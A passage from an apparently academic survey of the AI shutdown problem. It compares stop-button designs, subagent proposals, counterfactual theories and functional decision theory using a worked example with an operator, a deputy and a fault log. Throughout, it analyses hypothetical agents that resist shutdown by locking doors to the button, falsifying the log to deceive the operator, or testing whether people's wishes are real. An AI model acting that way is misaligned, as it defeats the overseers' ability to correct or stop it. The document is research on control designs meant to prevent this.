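Another objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that the real button works and protect itself. Holtman replies that this confuses two agents. Only the agent in the planning world has the paperclip reward. The real agent carries out the actions that the planning produces, and if we describe it as having a goal, that is its goal. This is correct for the design he specifies, where the planning world is separate and nothing else chooses actions. It is less reassuring for a system that learns its behaviour as a whole, because nothing guarantees that such a system keeps the two agents separate.

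### Whether the agent would notice

An online post, *Stop button*, overwrites the human's wish to press. Let $B$ measure whether the button goes down and the AI then shuts down, and let $V$ be whatever utility function the AI had before. The subscript $s$ marks the value a quantity would have if a human tried to press the button, and $f$ the value it would have if nobody tried. The AI maximises

$$B_s + V_f.$$

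Blocking the button lowers $B_s$, and pressing it needlessly lowers $V_f$. The post considers a range of cases, including one where a friendly AI does so well that people decide it should never stop, so they destroy the button. Destroying the button scores badly on $B_s$, so the AI has a reason to talk them out of it.

To compute the two terms, the AI runs its model of the world and resets the wish to the chosen value at every step. The author suggests using separate models for physics and people, and replacing the model of people. The simulated people in the replacement have to try to press the button in realistic and sufficiently varied ways. Otherwise the AI might leave the button accessible only to somebody who behaves very oddly. This is the problem of choosing among brain states again, with the training data determining the weights.

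The author admits several flaws. The AI would watch people obsessively for signs that they want to press the button. It would want to keep them alive, since dead people can't want to press it, but possibly in terrible conditions. It would also have no reason to make the button stop plans it had already set in motion, so it could shut down while its drones carried on.

A commenter objected that a capable agent would notice when nobody was overwriting the decision. In the commenter's example, people see the AI preparing to kill everyone and want to press the button to stop it. The AI locks the doors to the button. It reasons that these people want to press it because of what they have seen, whereas its utility function is about people who want to press it because of an intervention.

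The author replied, in effect, with the consistency property. If people already want to press, supposing that they want to changes nothing, so $B_s$ is whether they would succeed, and locking the doors lowers it. The author added that in training the intervention would often come partway through a scenario, after the AI had given people real reasons to object, so the AI would also have learned to let people press for ordinary reasons.

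The commenter objected that an AI trained in such scenarios could find out which kind it was in by frightening people and seeing whether they tried to press the button. If they did, it could help them, and if they didn't, it could pursue $V$. In the author's view, training gives the AI no incentive to frighten anyone, because the intervention fixes what people want regardless of what the AI does. The commenter thought that a capable AI would try to work out its situation anyway, because doing so is useful in so many other tasks. Evolution never selected specifically for inventing condoms either, but it produced minds that could invent them. In the real world, such an AI would find people whose wishes depended on its behaviour, which had never happened in training, and its utility function might not determine what it should do.

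The reply succeeds for an agent that works out $B_s + V_f$ from a model of the world. Such an agent knows that nobody has overwritten the operator's wish, and it calculates two hypothetical numbers, as a person can calculate what would happen if a bridge collapsed without believing that it has. The objection is much stronger against an agent that has only practised in altered scenarios. The more that agent knows about people, the more easily it can tell an altered person from a real one. If someone has just read that there is a fault, knows the rule and calmly leaves the button alone, the agent has good evidence of an intervention.

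In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, John Wentworth and David Lorell assign each supposition to a separate subagent. One maximises the normal utility function and acts as though the button will stay up, $do(\text{unpressed})$. The other maximises a shutdown utility function and acts as though the button will go down, $do(\text{pressed})$. The AI takes an action only if both agree to it, and otherwise takes a harmless default action. Since each subagent is certain the button will end up in the state it assumes, it will readily promise the other full control if the button ends up in the opposite state. Once the button's state is known, the subagent that was right takes over.

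An intervention that holds the button up however the coin lands removes the incentive to build the arm in *Corrigibility* that presses the button on tails, because the agent expects 5 with or without the arm. A reply in the discussion of the proposal explains that the subagents act as though no mechanism could cause a press. The same reply concedes that the design probably inherits the usual failures of causal decision theory when somebody predicts or simulates the agent, and suggests also intervening on every simulated copy of the button.

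Acting on a false certainty can also lose the AI money. Even if the operator is about to press the button, the first subagent will pay 99 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar only if the button stays up. Another commenter noted that outsiders with more accurate beliefs could take the AI's money this way.

In the worked example, the two subagents would disagree about the log, because their interventions overwrite the button and leave the operator's decision alone. The first expects her to decide to press, find the button up and cut the power. That outcome is worth 3 to it, and falsifying the log would get it 8. The second expects the button to go down. If the log looks clean, she won't have decided to press, so she will cut the power when she sees that the button has gone down by itself. The second subagent therefore vetoes the falsified log if it prefers an orderly shutdown to a power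 cut, but has no objection if it cares only that the machine stops.

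## Changing what led to the decision

If we intervene directly on the operator's decision, she has no reason for not pressing. We can give her a reason by changing something earlier, such as the fault, the log or her training. Other things then change too, and the agent's payoff depends on which ones.

### A broken law or a different past

In a deterministic world, if the operator hadn't pressed, either a law of nature would have failed or the past would have been different all the way back. *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* points out that two worlds with the same deterministic laws can differ at one time only if they differ at every earlier time. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, illustrates the puzzle with a blink. If you had blinked once more while reading the last sentence, it seems that the distant past would have been the same and that the laws would have been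 too, but in a deterministic world these can't both be right.

David Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, keeps the past and gives up the laws. He imagines that President Nixon had a button connected to a fully automatic and faultless system for launching nuclear missiles. Nixon never pressed it, but if he had, there would have been a nuclear war. Kit Fine had objected that Lewis's closest-worlds theory makes this false, because a world where something stops the war is more like ours. Lewis replies by comparing four worlds:

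- A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, against our laws, and he presses. Until shortly before that, everything matches our world exactly, and afterwards everything obeys our laws, so the war happens.
- No law ever fails, and Nixon presses because the whole past was different.
- The extra neurons fire, he presses, and then another small miracle stops the signal in the wire. There is no war, but his fingerprints are on the button and there is less gin in his bottle.
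- The extra neurons fire, he presses, and an enormous miracle then removes every trace, including the fingerprints, his memories and the light that has already left through the window.

Lewis ranks the kinds of similarity so that the first world comes out closest. Avoiding large, widespread violations of law matters most, which rules out the complete cover-up. Maximizing the region that matches ours perfectly comes second, which rules out the world with a different past. Avoiding small violations comes third, which rules out the stopped signal, since it takes an extra miracle and doesn't restore a perfect match. Approximate similarity, such as the absence of a war, counts for little or nothing.

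On Lewis's account, a small miracle occurs in the operator's brain just before she decides. The fault, the log and the deputy stay as they are, because changing the deputy's decision would require another miracle. The agent gets 6, the same as when Pearl's procedure overwrites the operator's decision.

Lewis doesn't say which neurons misfire. He allows a short transition before the supposed event. Without one, a match that was a foot from the matchbox until the moment it was struck would have had to travel a foot in no time. But he hopes there is no definite fact about how the transition would go, since otherwise the recent past would seem to depend on the present. So the agent can't use his account to work out whether the operator would have forgotten the fault or stopped trusting the button, and in a detailed model of her brain the two possibilities have different payoffs.

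There is also a dispute about whether Lewis's ranking keeps the past fixed, which he argues for rather than simply stipulates. He argues that one small miracle is enough to leave the actual course of events, but that returning to it exactly would take a huge one, because every event leaves so many traces. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000) argues that, for thermodynamically irreversible processes, Lewis's analysis often fails to make the future depend on the past and not the reverse. An engineer who wants the log held fixed would do better to stipulate that directly.

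The alternative is *backtracking*, which keeps the laws and changes what came before. Lewis accepts that people sometimes reason this way, and borrows an example. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis thinks either conclusion can be right in a suitable context, but that we soon return to holding the past fixed. He also warns that unlimited backtracking would make counterfactuals useless, because we know far too little to work out what a different past would have led to.

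Dorr argues in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* that history would have been different all the way back, but typically only very slightly until shortly before the event. In the operator's case, some particles would always have been in slightly different places, the machine would still have developed its fault, and her neurons would have fired differently at the last moment. The agent would again get 6. So Lewis and Dorr can agree about the payoff even though they disagree about the physics, at least if nothing the agent cares about depends on it.

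### Bets on the laws and on the past

Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, describes what can go wrong if something does. Suppose you are certain that no law of nature is ever broken, and someone offers you a choice of two bets:

| | No law is broken | A law is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

You should obviously take A, but on Lewis's account B looks better whichever bet you take. If you take A and win $10, a law would have failed had you taken B, so you would have won $11. If you take B and win $1, a law would have failed had you taken A, so you would have won nothing. Dorr's account favours B in the same way if the bets are instead about whether the universe began in a particular state and you are certain that it did.

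A shutdown agent can make this mistake about someone else's choice. With Armstrong's correction, the agent plans as if the operator won't press the button. Suppose it can pay 1 for a ticket that pays 11 if a law of nature fails in the operator's brain. The agent knows that she will press and that no law will fail, so the ticket is worthless. But if it evaluates "had she not pressed" as Lewis does, it assumes that a law would have failed, so it expects 16 with the ticket and 6 without it.

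Gallow argues that if you had chosen differently, no law would have failed and the universe would have begun in the same way. He evaluates each claim in a separate causal model, holding fixed whatever your choice doesn't influence. The first model contains your choice and whether a law fails. Your choice doesn't influence the laws, so they would have held. The second model contains your choice and the initial state of the universe. Your choice doesn't influence that state either, so it would have been the same. This account correctly implies that the agent's ticket is worthless.

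Together, though, the laws and the initial state guarantee the choice you actually made. It seems to follow that if you had chosen differently, you would have chosen the same. Gallow avoids this by requiring that the variables in a correct model can take any combination of values. The actual laws and initial state rule out a different choice, so no correct model includes the laws, the initial state and your choice as variables.

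Gallow has to reject the plausible logical principle that if $Q$ would have been true and $R$ would have been true, then anything they jointly guarantee would have been true as well. His theory also doesn't settle whether, had you chosen differently, either a law would have failed or the initial state would have been different. He considers a bet that both the laws hold and the universe began as it did, and says it is unclear which side you should take.

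An agent that simulates the other outcome in physical detail has to specify a starting state and laws, which a philosopher can leave open. In the six-line model of the worked example, Gallow's method deletes the equation for the operator's decision and gives 6, which supports the figure from the intervention. The method also shows why the agent shouldn't draw conclusions about physics from that figure.

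### Keeping all the equations

An equation in the agent's world model need not be a law of nature. If the operator's neurons fire differently because some particles started out elsewhere, the laws of physics still hold but $D := f(L)$ is false. Backtracking within the model is stricter than keeping only the laws of physics, because it keeps all the model's equations.

Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give a formal method for doing this. They change only the background variables. In their example, three quantities depend on three background variables:

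$$X := U_X, \qquad Y := X + U_Y, \qquad Z := X + Y + U_Z.$$

We observe $X = 1$, $Y = 2$ and $Z = 2$, so the background variables are 1, 1 and $-1$. If an intervention had set $Y$ to 3, $X$ would have stayed at 1 and $Z$ would have been 3. If we instead keep the equations and change the background variables to get $Y = 3$, $U_X + U_Y$ has to equal 3, which can happen in infinitely many ways. Raising only $U_Y$ to 2 gives $Z = 3$ again. Raising only $U_X$ to 2 also raises $X$, so $Z = 4$. Splitting the increase equally between them gives $Z = 3.5$.

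To choose among these, the method needs a measure of how close each alternative is to what actually happened. Let $u$ be the actual setting of the background variables and $u^*$ an alternative one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a probability distribution $P_B(u^* \mid u)$, which they call the *backtracking conditional*. Given evidence $e$ about the actual world and the supposition that the operator doesn't press, each alternative gets the weight

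$$P_B(u^* \mid D^* = 0, e) \;\propto \sum_{u \text{ where } e \text{ holds}} P(u)\, P_B(u^* \mid u) \quad \text{if } u^* \text{ gives } D = 0,$$

and zero otherwise. The symbol $\propto$ means that we rescale the weights to add up to 1. We then run the unchanged equations from each $u^*$ and average the results.

One natural choice is to make $P_B(u^* \mid u)$ proportional to $e^{-d(u^*, u)}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two settings (and $e$ is the usual mathematical constant). If the example uses normal distributions centred on the actual values, and $r$ is the variance allowed for $U_X$ divided by the variance allowed for $U_Y$, then the expected value of $Z$ is

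$$3 + \frac{r}{1 + r}.$$

This can be anywhere between 3 and 4. At the opposite extreme, a modeller can ignore what actually happened and use only the prior probability, by setting $P_B(u^* \mid u) = P(u^*)$.

The fault is the only background variable in the shutdown example, so the operator leaves the button alone only if there is no fault. In that case, the agent gets 10.

To allow for a clean log on a faulty machine, we have to add a background variable for errors in the log. Let $E = 1$ if the log misses a fault, and replace the equation for the log with

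$$L := F \times (1 - E).$$

In fact $F = 1$ and $E = 0$. The operator would not have pressed if $F$ had been 0, or if $F$ had stayed at 1 and $E$ had been 1. In the second case the machine runs on with its fault, the deputy sees the same clean log, and the agent gets 8. If the backtracking conditional gives weight $p$ to settings without a fault and weight $q$ to a fault that the log misses, the value of her not pressing is

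$$\frac{10p + 8q}{p + q}.$$

This resembles the fraction from stuck buttons and misread logs, but there the weights were the agent's own probabilities, and both shrank to zero as the agent became certain. Here the designers choose $p$ and $q$, which can stay positive even if the agent is certain that there is a fault and that the log is accurate. So the value is always defined, but the six lines don't specify which weights the designers should use.

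The designers can avoid choosing weights by deciding what to hold fixed. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes that fixing suitable variables allows a smooth transition from allowing backtracking to forbidding it. If the designers hold the fault fixed, only an error in the log can explain a different decision by the operator, and the value is 8. If they also hold the log fixed, nothing is left to change and the question has no answer. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which interventions don't have. For the same reason, the agent can't work out what would have happened if the operator had left her button alone while the deputy pressed his, because both apply $f$ to the same log.

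The designers could give the operator a background variable of her own, such as whether she misreads the log. Changing only that variable does not affect the deputy and gives 6. Raising $U_Y$ in the numerical example worked the same way and also gave the same result as the intervention.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a way to combine the two methods by attaching a switch to each equation. In its normal position the equation applies, and in any other position the switch sets the variable directly. The switches count as extra background variables, so the backtracking conditional now covers how readily each equation fails as well as how readily each earlier condition changes. Holding the ordinary background variables fixed and flipping one switch gives the intervention, while holding the switches fixed gives pure backtracking. For the operator, the designers would have to weigh an unexplained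 lapse, worth 6, against a bad log and a sound machine.

### How not pressing comes to look like a repair

Backtracking answers don't depend on which variable causes which. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models give the same answers whenever their equations produce the same values from every setting of the background variables. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ always have the same value, backtracking gives the same answers whether $X$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X$, or a background variable causes both.

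In the original six lines, the fault, the log and the two decisions always have the same value. We could rewrite the equations so that the operator's decision comes first and causes the fault, without changing any backtracking answer. An agent that plans with these answers will therefore act as if it could repair the machine by getting the operator not to press.

Suppose the agent can distract her so that she forgets about the button, but doing so lowers its payoff by 3. In reality, the machine is still faulty and the deputy still presses, so the agent gets $6 - 3 = 3$. That is less than the 4 it gets from an orderly shutdown, so it should leave her alone. But if the agent values her not pressing at 10, it expects $10 - 3 = 7$ and distracts her. The faulty machine then keeps running, and the agent is also worse off.

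If the agent uses 10 only to compute its compensation for being shut down, that figure still keeps it from falsifying the log, which the intervention's figure of 6 doesn't. But the agent now gets the equivalent of 10 whether or not the machine has a fault, so it won't give up anything to prevent or repair faults. With the figure of 6, it would give up as much as 4 to have a sound machine, and with the figure of 8, which comes from the clean log on a faulty machine, it would give up as much as 2.

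It would also bet against its own evidence. Just after reading a log that shows a fault, it would buy a ticket that costs 1 and pays 11 if there is no fault. This is Gallow's bet on the past, with the fault in place of the beginning of the universe.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend backtracking for diagnosis, where one asks what would have had to be different for a result to come out another way, as when a bank's customer wants to understand why a program refused a loan. They don't recommend it for predicting the effects of a change. People seem to make a similar distinction. In experiments they cite by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues, people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a supposed event, and mostly didn't when asked about its effects. The shutdown agent's question, what it would have received if the operator hadn't pressed the button, is about effects.

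### What she would have decided had the agent acted differently

The agent can ask what the operator would have decided if it had falsified the log. The log would have been clean, and $f(0) = 0$, so she would not have pressed. The answer is the value of $f$ at another input, and it requires neither a miracle nor a change to her past before the agent acts. The supposition is about the agent's own conduct, which it already has to treat as open when it plans.

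Armstrong and O'Rourke use this kind of question to design a reward. Suppose designers want an agent to receive reward $R_0$ if an event $X$ happens and $R_1$ if it doesn't. If the agent can influence $X$, it may bring about whichever outcome gives it more reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke replace $X$ with $Y$, the event that $X$ *would have happened* if the agent had followed a fixed default policy $\pi_0$ from the start. They call this method the *policy counterfactual*.

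Let $s$ be a possible starting state of the world, $h$ the agent's observations and actions so far, and $\mu$ its world model. For a complete history $h_n$, let $I_X(h_n)$ be 1 if $X$ happens in it and 0 if not. The probability of $Y$ is then

$$I_Y(h) = \sum_s \mu(s_0 = s \mid h) \sum_{h_n} \mu(h_n \mid s_0 = s, \pi_0)\, I_X(h_n).$$

The inner sum is the probability of $X$ if the world starts in state $s$ and the agent follows the default policy. The outer sum averages this over the agent's current beliefs about how the world started. The agent maximises $I_Y R_0 + (1 - I_Y) R_1$.

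Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that $Y$ is *unriggable*, meaning that the agent can't influence it. The only policy in the inner sum is the default one, so what the agent actually does doesn't affect that sum. The agent can learn more about the starting state, which changes the weights in the outer sum, but it can't change what that state was. It also can't expect to shift its estimate in a chosen direction, because the average of its possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, equals its present one.

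Their example is a robot at a concert that hands out "over 18" wristbands at the door and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the visitors are adults, and a visitor's apparent age is right two thirds of the time. The robot can give a wristband, refuse one, or ask for identification, and it loses 1 if it asks. If it wrongly gives or refuses a wristband, there is a 1% chance that a human corrects the mistake and the robot loses 1. At the bar it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

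A robot gives every visitor a wristband because it can then expect 0.99 per visitor, since nearly everyone can buy a drink. If it gave wristbands only to visitors who look old enough, it could expect about 0.50.

Armstrong and O'Rourke then make the reward at the bar depend on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification. Identification always reveals the truth, so $I_Y$ is the probability that the visitor is an adult. Handing out extra wristbands no longer helps, and the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. The robot never has to follow the default policy of always asking, which would earn it $-1$ on average.

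For the shutdown agent, $X$ can be the operator's press, $R_0$ a reward for shutting down and $R_1$ its normal reward. Let the default policy be to leave the log alone and do nothing else. If there is a fault, the operator would have pressed under that policy, so $I_Y = 1$ and the agent receives the shutdown reward even if it falsifies the log. It has no reason to deceive her to get the other reward. The calculation predicts one decision under the default policy and picks the reward that goes with it, so it never needs a value for the decision she doesn't make.

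But Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the method is no use if people are supposed to control the agent through $X$ in the actual world. Suppose the machine is sound, but the agent starts dismantling the mains switch and the operator presses the button when she sees this. Under the default policy the agent would have left the switch alone and she would not have pressed, so $I_Y = 0$ and the agent still gets its normal reward. Her press doesn't change what the agent is trying to achieve. The method leaves out exactly those presses that the agent's own behaviour provokes, which are among the most important. They offer another method, the causal counterfactual, for cases where the real event has to matter.

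### An operator with a different brain

The designers can also leave the log unchanged and suppose that the operator follows a different rule. Jessica Taylor, who devised causal indifference, has made a similar proposal, *policy-dependent source code*, about an agent's own choices.

Taylor imagines a robot that reads its own source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it considers what would have happened if it had taken action Y. Given what the robot had observed, program A returns X, so supposing that A returned Y leads to a contradiction. Taylor's solution is that if the robot had taken Y, it would have had different code, B, and would have found B when it looked. Something would have caused its programmers to write B instead of A. Tracing the causes back eventually leads to different initial conditions, different laws, a random event or a different position in the world.

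For the operator, a brain scan replaces the source code. If she had seen the fault and not pressed the button, the scan would have shown a function other than $f$. The agent's payoff then depends on why her function was different. If the difference is hers alone, perhaps because she has got into the habit of ignoring logs, the deputy still presses the button and the agent gets 6. If the difference comes from training she shared with the deputy, neither of them presses it and the agent gets 8.

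The designers also have to say what the operator's new rule does with a clean log, since she might never press or might press only when the log shows no fault. Suppose the deputy keeps the usual rule and the agent is deciding whether to falsify the log. If the operator never presses, falsifying the log deceives the deputy and raises the agent's payoff from 6 to 8. If she presses only when the log shows no fault, the false log makes her shut the agent down, and the payoff stays at 6.

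A critic of Taylor's proposal objected that a world with a different program may be strange in other ways. Suppose an agent has chosen between left and right many times, and left has always given a reward of 10, while right gives 5. To consider going right, the agent has to imagine having code that goes right despite everything it has learned. Such code might be most likely in a world where this choice hardly ever comes up and where right would probably give 100. The agent would then go right and get 5. As the critic said, whether that strange world is better or worse than the normal one doesn't seem relevant to the choice.

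The critic also thought that the agent might never learn to stop. Suppose that some programs mostly go left but occasionally go right, and that a tenth of the worlds containing such programs have very large rewards. Then one of these high-reward worlds probably contains a program that goes right about every tenth time. Whenever the real agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, it has a reason to copy that program, because doing anything else would prove that it isn't the one in the high-reward world. The critic admitted that this argument was loose.

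Taylor replied that the alternative is even stranger. If an agent supposes that it went right, the easiest explanation is that it doesn't simply maximise the reward it had in mind. It is much harder to imagine a program that does maximise this reward returning "right". Taylor accepted that the strange worlds could cause problems and compared the case to the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. Taylor did not consider the proposal fully worked out, and expected it to have a lot in common with decision theories that treat one's own acts as evidence.

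The objection is at least as serious for the operator. A company that trains people to ignore faults probably neglects its machines too, and may have no mains switch or second site. If the agent works out the most likely world in which the operator has a different brain, its compensation will depend on how it would fare at that company. Taylor's reply doesn't help here, because it compares a different program only with the same program returning a different output. The designers could instead change the operator's rule and hold the company, the machine and the deputy's rule fixed.

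That is also an intervention, but on her rule instead of her decision, and it gives 6. It avoids one problem with overwriting the decision, because she now has a lasting reason for what she does. If the deputy calls, she can tell him that she never presses the button.

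## Changing the output of the operator's decision function

Only the last of the five changes, in which the operator applies $f$ correctly but $f(1)$ is 0, is logically impossible. Some decision theorists think that agents need such suppositions anyway, because the same function can be computed in several places.

### Everything that computes the function

The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs, each of which cooperates or defects. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program that overwrites only its own action, as in Pearl's procedure, calculates that it gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. A program that follows *functional decision theory* instead calculates what would happen if the function it computes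 returned "cooperate". The other program computes the same function, so it would cooperate too. Both therefore cooperate and get 2.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two such programs *subjunctively depends* on the function. They compare the programs to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If one displays 7336, so will the other, even if their designs differ and neither affects the other. But if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. When the agent supposes that the function had a different output, it should change everything that depends on that output and nothing else.

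Designers can borrow this kind of supposition for the operator without making the agent follow functional decision theory in its own choices. Let $\varphi$ be the value of $f(1)$, and rewrite two of the six lines:

- Operator's decision: $D := \varphi$ if $L = 1$, otherwise $f(0)$
- Deputy's decision: $D' := \varphi$ if $L = 1$, otherwise $f(0)$

Setting $\varphi$ to 0 doesn't change the fault or the log, since neither depends on $f$. Neither the operator nor the deputy presses. Both sites keep running, the agent gets 8, and the correction for utility indifference is $+4$.

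With this figure the agent has no reason to falsify the log, since it would also get 8 by doing so. Overwriting both decisions had the same effect, but changing $\varphi$ covers, in one step, everyone who applies $f$. It does not cover anyone who reads the log and applies a different rule.

Changing the output of $f$ also changes the agent's forecast, because the agent forecasts the operator's decision by running $f$ on the log. If $f(1)$ were 0, the agent would have forecast that she wouldn't press. Suppose an engineer cuts the power if the agent's forecast differs from what the operator does. If we overwrite only her decision, the forecast is wrong, the engineer cuts the power, the deputy presses as usual and the agent gets 3. If we change $f$ for the operator and the deputy but not in the agent's simulation, the engineer still cuts the power and the agent gets 5. If we change $f$ everywhere,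 the forecast is right and the agent gets 8.

But the forecast may already have had effects. Suppose that this morning the agent predicted that the operator would press, and cancelled a delivery of parts that would have been worth 1 to it if it kept running. If $f(1)$ had been 0, the agent would have predicted no press and kept the order, so it now values her not pressing at 9. With the correction, the agent plans as if she won't press, so it clears floor space for the parts it cancelled.

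The designers want the supposition to keep the agent from gaining by influencing anyone's decision, which is a reason to change the deputy's decision along with the operator's. They also want it to leave the agent right about everything else, which is a reason to leave the cancelled delivery unchanged. For the same reason, they may not want the agent to send supplies to a second site that is about to stop. Functional decision theory changes all of these together because they all depend on $f$. Designers who want only some of the changes have to choose them one by one, as they did when they overwrote decisions.

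### A graph with nodes for algorithms

Adding $\varphi$ to the worked example was easy because the equations already showed that the operator and the deputy use the same $f$. Soares and Fallenstein consider how an agent might do this in general. In their first of two attempts, the agent draws a graph with a node for each algorithm and nodes for physical events. In the prisoner's dilemma, arrows run from the node for the shared algorithm to both players' actions. The agent sets that node to each possible output in turn and works out what follows.

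Yudkowsky and Soares define their theory in this way. With $P$ for the agent's probabilities, $G$ for the graph, $x$ for its observations and $V$ for its payoff, the agent chooses

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[V \mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x) = a)\big].$$

The $do$ is Pearl's intervention, applied to a function's output instead of a physical act. For the shutdown agent, the expression is $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\varphi = 0)]$. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred a more general operation, written $\mathtt{true}$, that would take any logical sentence and return the agent's probabilities supposing it is true. They didn't know how to define one, so they required somebody to supply the graph. They also had no method for working out which arrows start from a function's output, as Pearl had for working out causal arrows from observation and experiment,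 and they called this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

An engineer can give the operator a clean log or a log with a fault and watch how she and the deputy each respond, but nobody can set $f(1)$ to 0 and watch what happens. The agent has to find the arrows from $\varphi$ by recognising that the two people follow the same rule. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether an agent could still recognise two copies of an algorithm if one were written in a foreign programming language or deliberately obscured. For example, the deputy's manual might put the operator's rule in different words, such as "leave the button up unless the log reports a fault".

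Inexact copies are harder. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the deputy related to $f$ in this way, the graph would need an arrow from $\varphi$ to his decision and another from a source of randomness. Supposing $f(1) = 0$ would then give

$$0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 6 = 7.6.$$

Changing the output of $f$ works if someone has told the agent how the deputy's decision is produced. But an algorithm can agree with $f$ most of the time without containing or referring to it, and Soares and Fallenstein see no clear rule for what should happen to that algorithm when $f$ changes.

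Yudkowsky and Soares consider avoiding the impossible supposition by asking what would happen if the agent used a different function, which is close to policy-dependent source code. They reject this because a predictor who has studied the agent's actual function would still predict that function's output. To make the prediction match the choice, the agent would have to suppose that the predictor treats the old function as if it behaved like the new one, which is again an impossible supposition. The same problem arises with the deputy. If the operator gets a new rule, the deputy still has $f$, unless the agent also supposes that the deputy's $f$ returns what the operator's new rule returns.

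### A search for proofs

The second attempt needs no graph. Soares and Fallenstein treat the whole environment as a program $E()$ that contains the agent's program $A()$ and computes the outcome. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome $o$ and each action $a$, it looks for a proof, in a standard theory of arithmetic, of

$$A() = a \;\to\; E() = o,$$

and it returns the first action for which it finds one. The proof does the work of the graph. It has to follow the effects of $A()$'s output wherever $A()$ occurs in $E()$, so nobody needs to point out the copies.

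In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent first looks for a proof that one of its actions gives the best outcome, 3. It finds none for either cooperating or defecting, because the opponent always makes the same choice as the agent. It then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating gives it, and cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein offer this procedure as a definition of the best action, not as a practical program, since running it would require determining whether a proof exists among infinitely many candidates.

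The method can fail badly when the agent analyses some other program. In their example, the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and the program under analysis always returns Low. Suppose the search tries Med before High:

1. The program always returns Low, so one can prove that it doesn't return Med.
2. An "if ... then" statement with a false "if" part is true, so one can also prove that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3.
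3. The search starts with outcome 3, finds this proof, and reports Med as the best action.

Med actually leads to 2. If the search had tried High first, it would have given the right answer, but only by luck, because the same false proof exists for every action that the program provably doesn't take.

The operator is like the program that always returns Low. When the log shows a fault, she presses, and the agent can prove $f(1) = 1$ in one line. So it can also prove that if $f(1) = 0$, its payoff is 10. It can prove every other payoff too, just as vacuism made every payoff true. The search stops at 10 only because 10 is the best payoff in the worked example and so comes first in the list. That 10 is unrelated to the payoff for a sound machine.

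The search also gives 10 whatever the agent does, because $f(1) = 0$ is false in every case. An agent with Armstrong's correction ranks its actions by what they would yield if the operator didn't press. If every action yields 10, the agent has no reason to prefer running the machine to wrecking it.

False proofs do no harm when $A()$ is the program that carries out the search. Soares and Fallenstein report that $A()$ then gets the best outcome it can provably attain. Suppose there were a proof that $A()$ doesn't take action $a$. Then there would also be a proof that taking $a$ gives the best outcome on the list. The search starts with that outcome, so it must return either $a$ or another action with a proof of the best outcome. If it returned $a$, $A()$ would take $a$, contradicting the proof that it doesn't. This can't happen if the theory of arithmetic is consistent, so the search returns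 the other action. Since $A()$ takes that action, the "if" part of the proved statement is true, and $A()$ gets the best outcome. If no action is provably untaken, false proofs of this kind can't arise.

The order of the search matters. A false proof makes an untaken action look as good as possible, so the searcher favors it. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, however, an agent choosing between 5 and 10 never tries the better action because a false proof makes that action look worthless.

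This fix depends on the searcher doing whatever the search returns, which the operator doesn't do. When the agent's search finds a proof that $f(1) = 0$ leads to 10, she still presses, so no contradiction arises. Limiting the search to short proofs wouldn't help with a one-line rule, since the proof that she presses is about as short as a proof can be. It might help with a long rulebook, but the answer would then depend on how long the agent searches.

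Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to handle cases like hers. They say their agents needn't evaluate impossible suppositions in general, only questions such as how somebody's prediction would change if the agent's own algorithm returned a different output. They expect this to be easier, and point out that people often manage to reason about how others predict them. A shutdown agent that asks about $f(1) = 0$ is asking about somebody else's algorithm, so it needs more than their theory is meant to provide.

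Proofs also don't give expected payoffs when the environment involves chance. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an agent might then compute its expected utility given $A() = a$. But if $A()$ doesn't return $a$, the agent is conditioning on an event with probability zero, just as the operator not pressing had probability zero.

### Probabilities on an impossible supposition

Supplying a graph avoids the false proofs, but leaves open what kind of probabilities the agent has once it supposes something impossible. One objection in Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* is that these probabilities violate the laws of probability. After supposing that a function returns something it doesn't, the agent is presumably still certain of elementary arithmetic, since it could hardly calculate anything if it were unsure whether 0 equals 1. But elementary arithmetic implies that the supposition is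 false, so the agent gives probability 1 both to arithmetic and to something arithmetic rules out.

Expected payoffs stop making sense when this happens. For example, the agent might suppose that $f(1) = 0$ while remaining certain of the table that defines $f$. It then concludes with probability 1 from the table that both people press and it gets 4, and with probability 1 from the supposition that neither presses and it gets 8. The expected payoff is therefore 4 + 8 = 12, although no outcome is worth more than 10.

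Kocurek answers that the agent can reinterpret its own logical words while the theorist's keep their classical meaning. With $\neg$ and $\wedge$ for the agent's "not" and "and", and $-$ and $\cap$ for the theorist's, an agent that supposes a contradiction can have

$$P(A \wedge \neg A) = 1, \qquad \text{while} \qquad P(A \cap -A) = 0.$$

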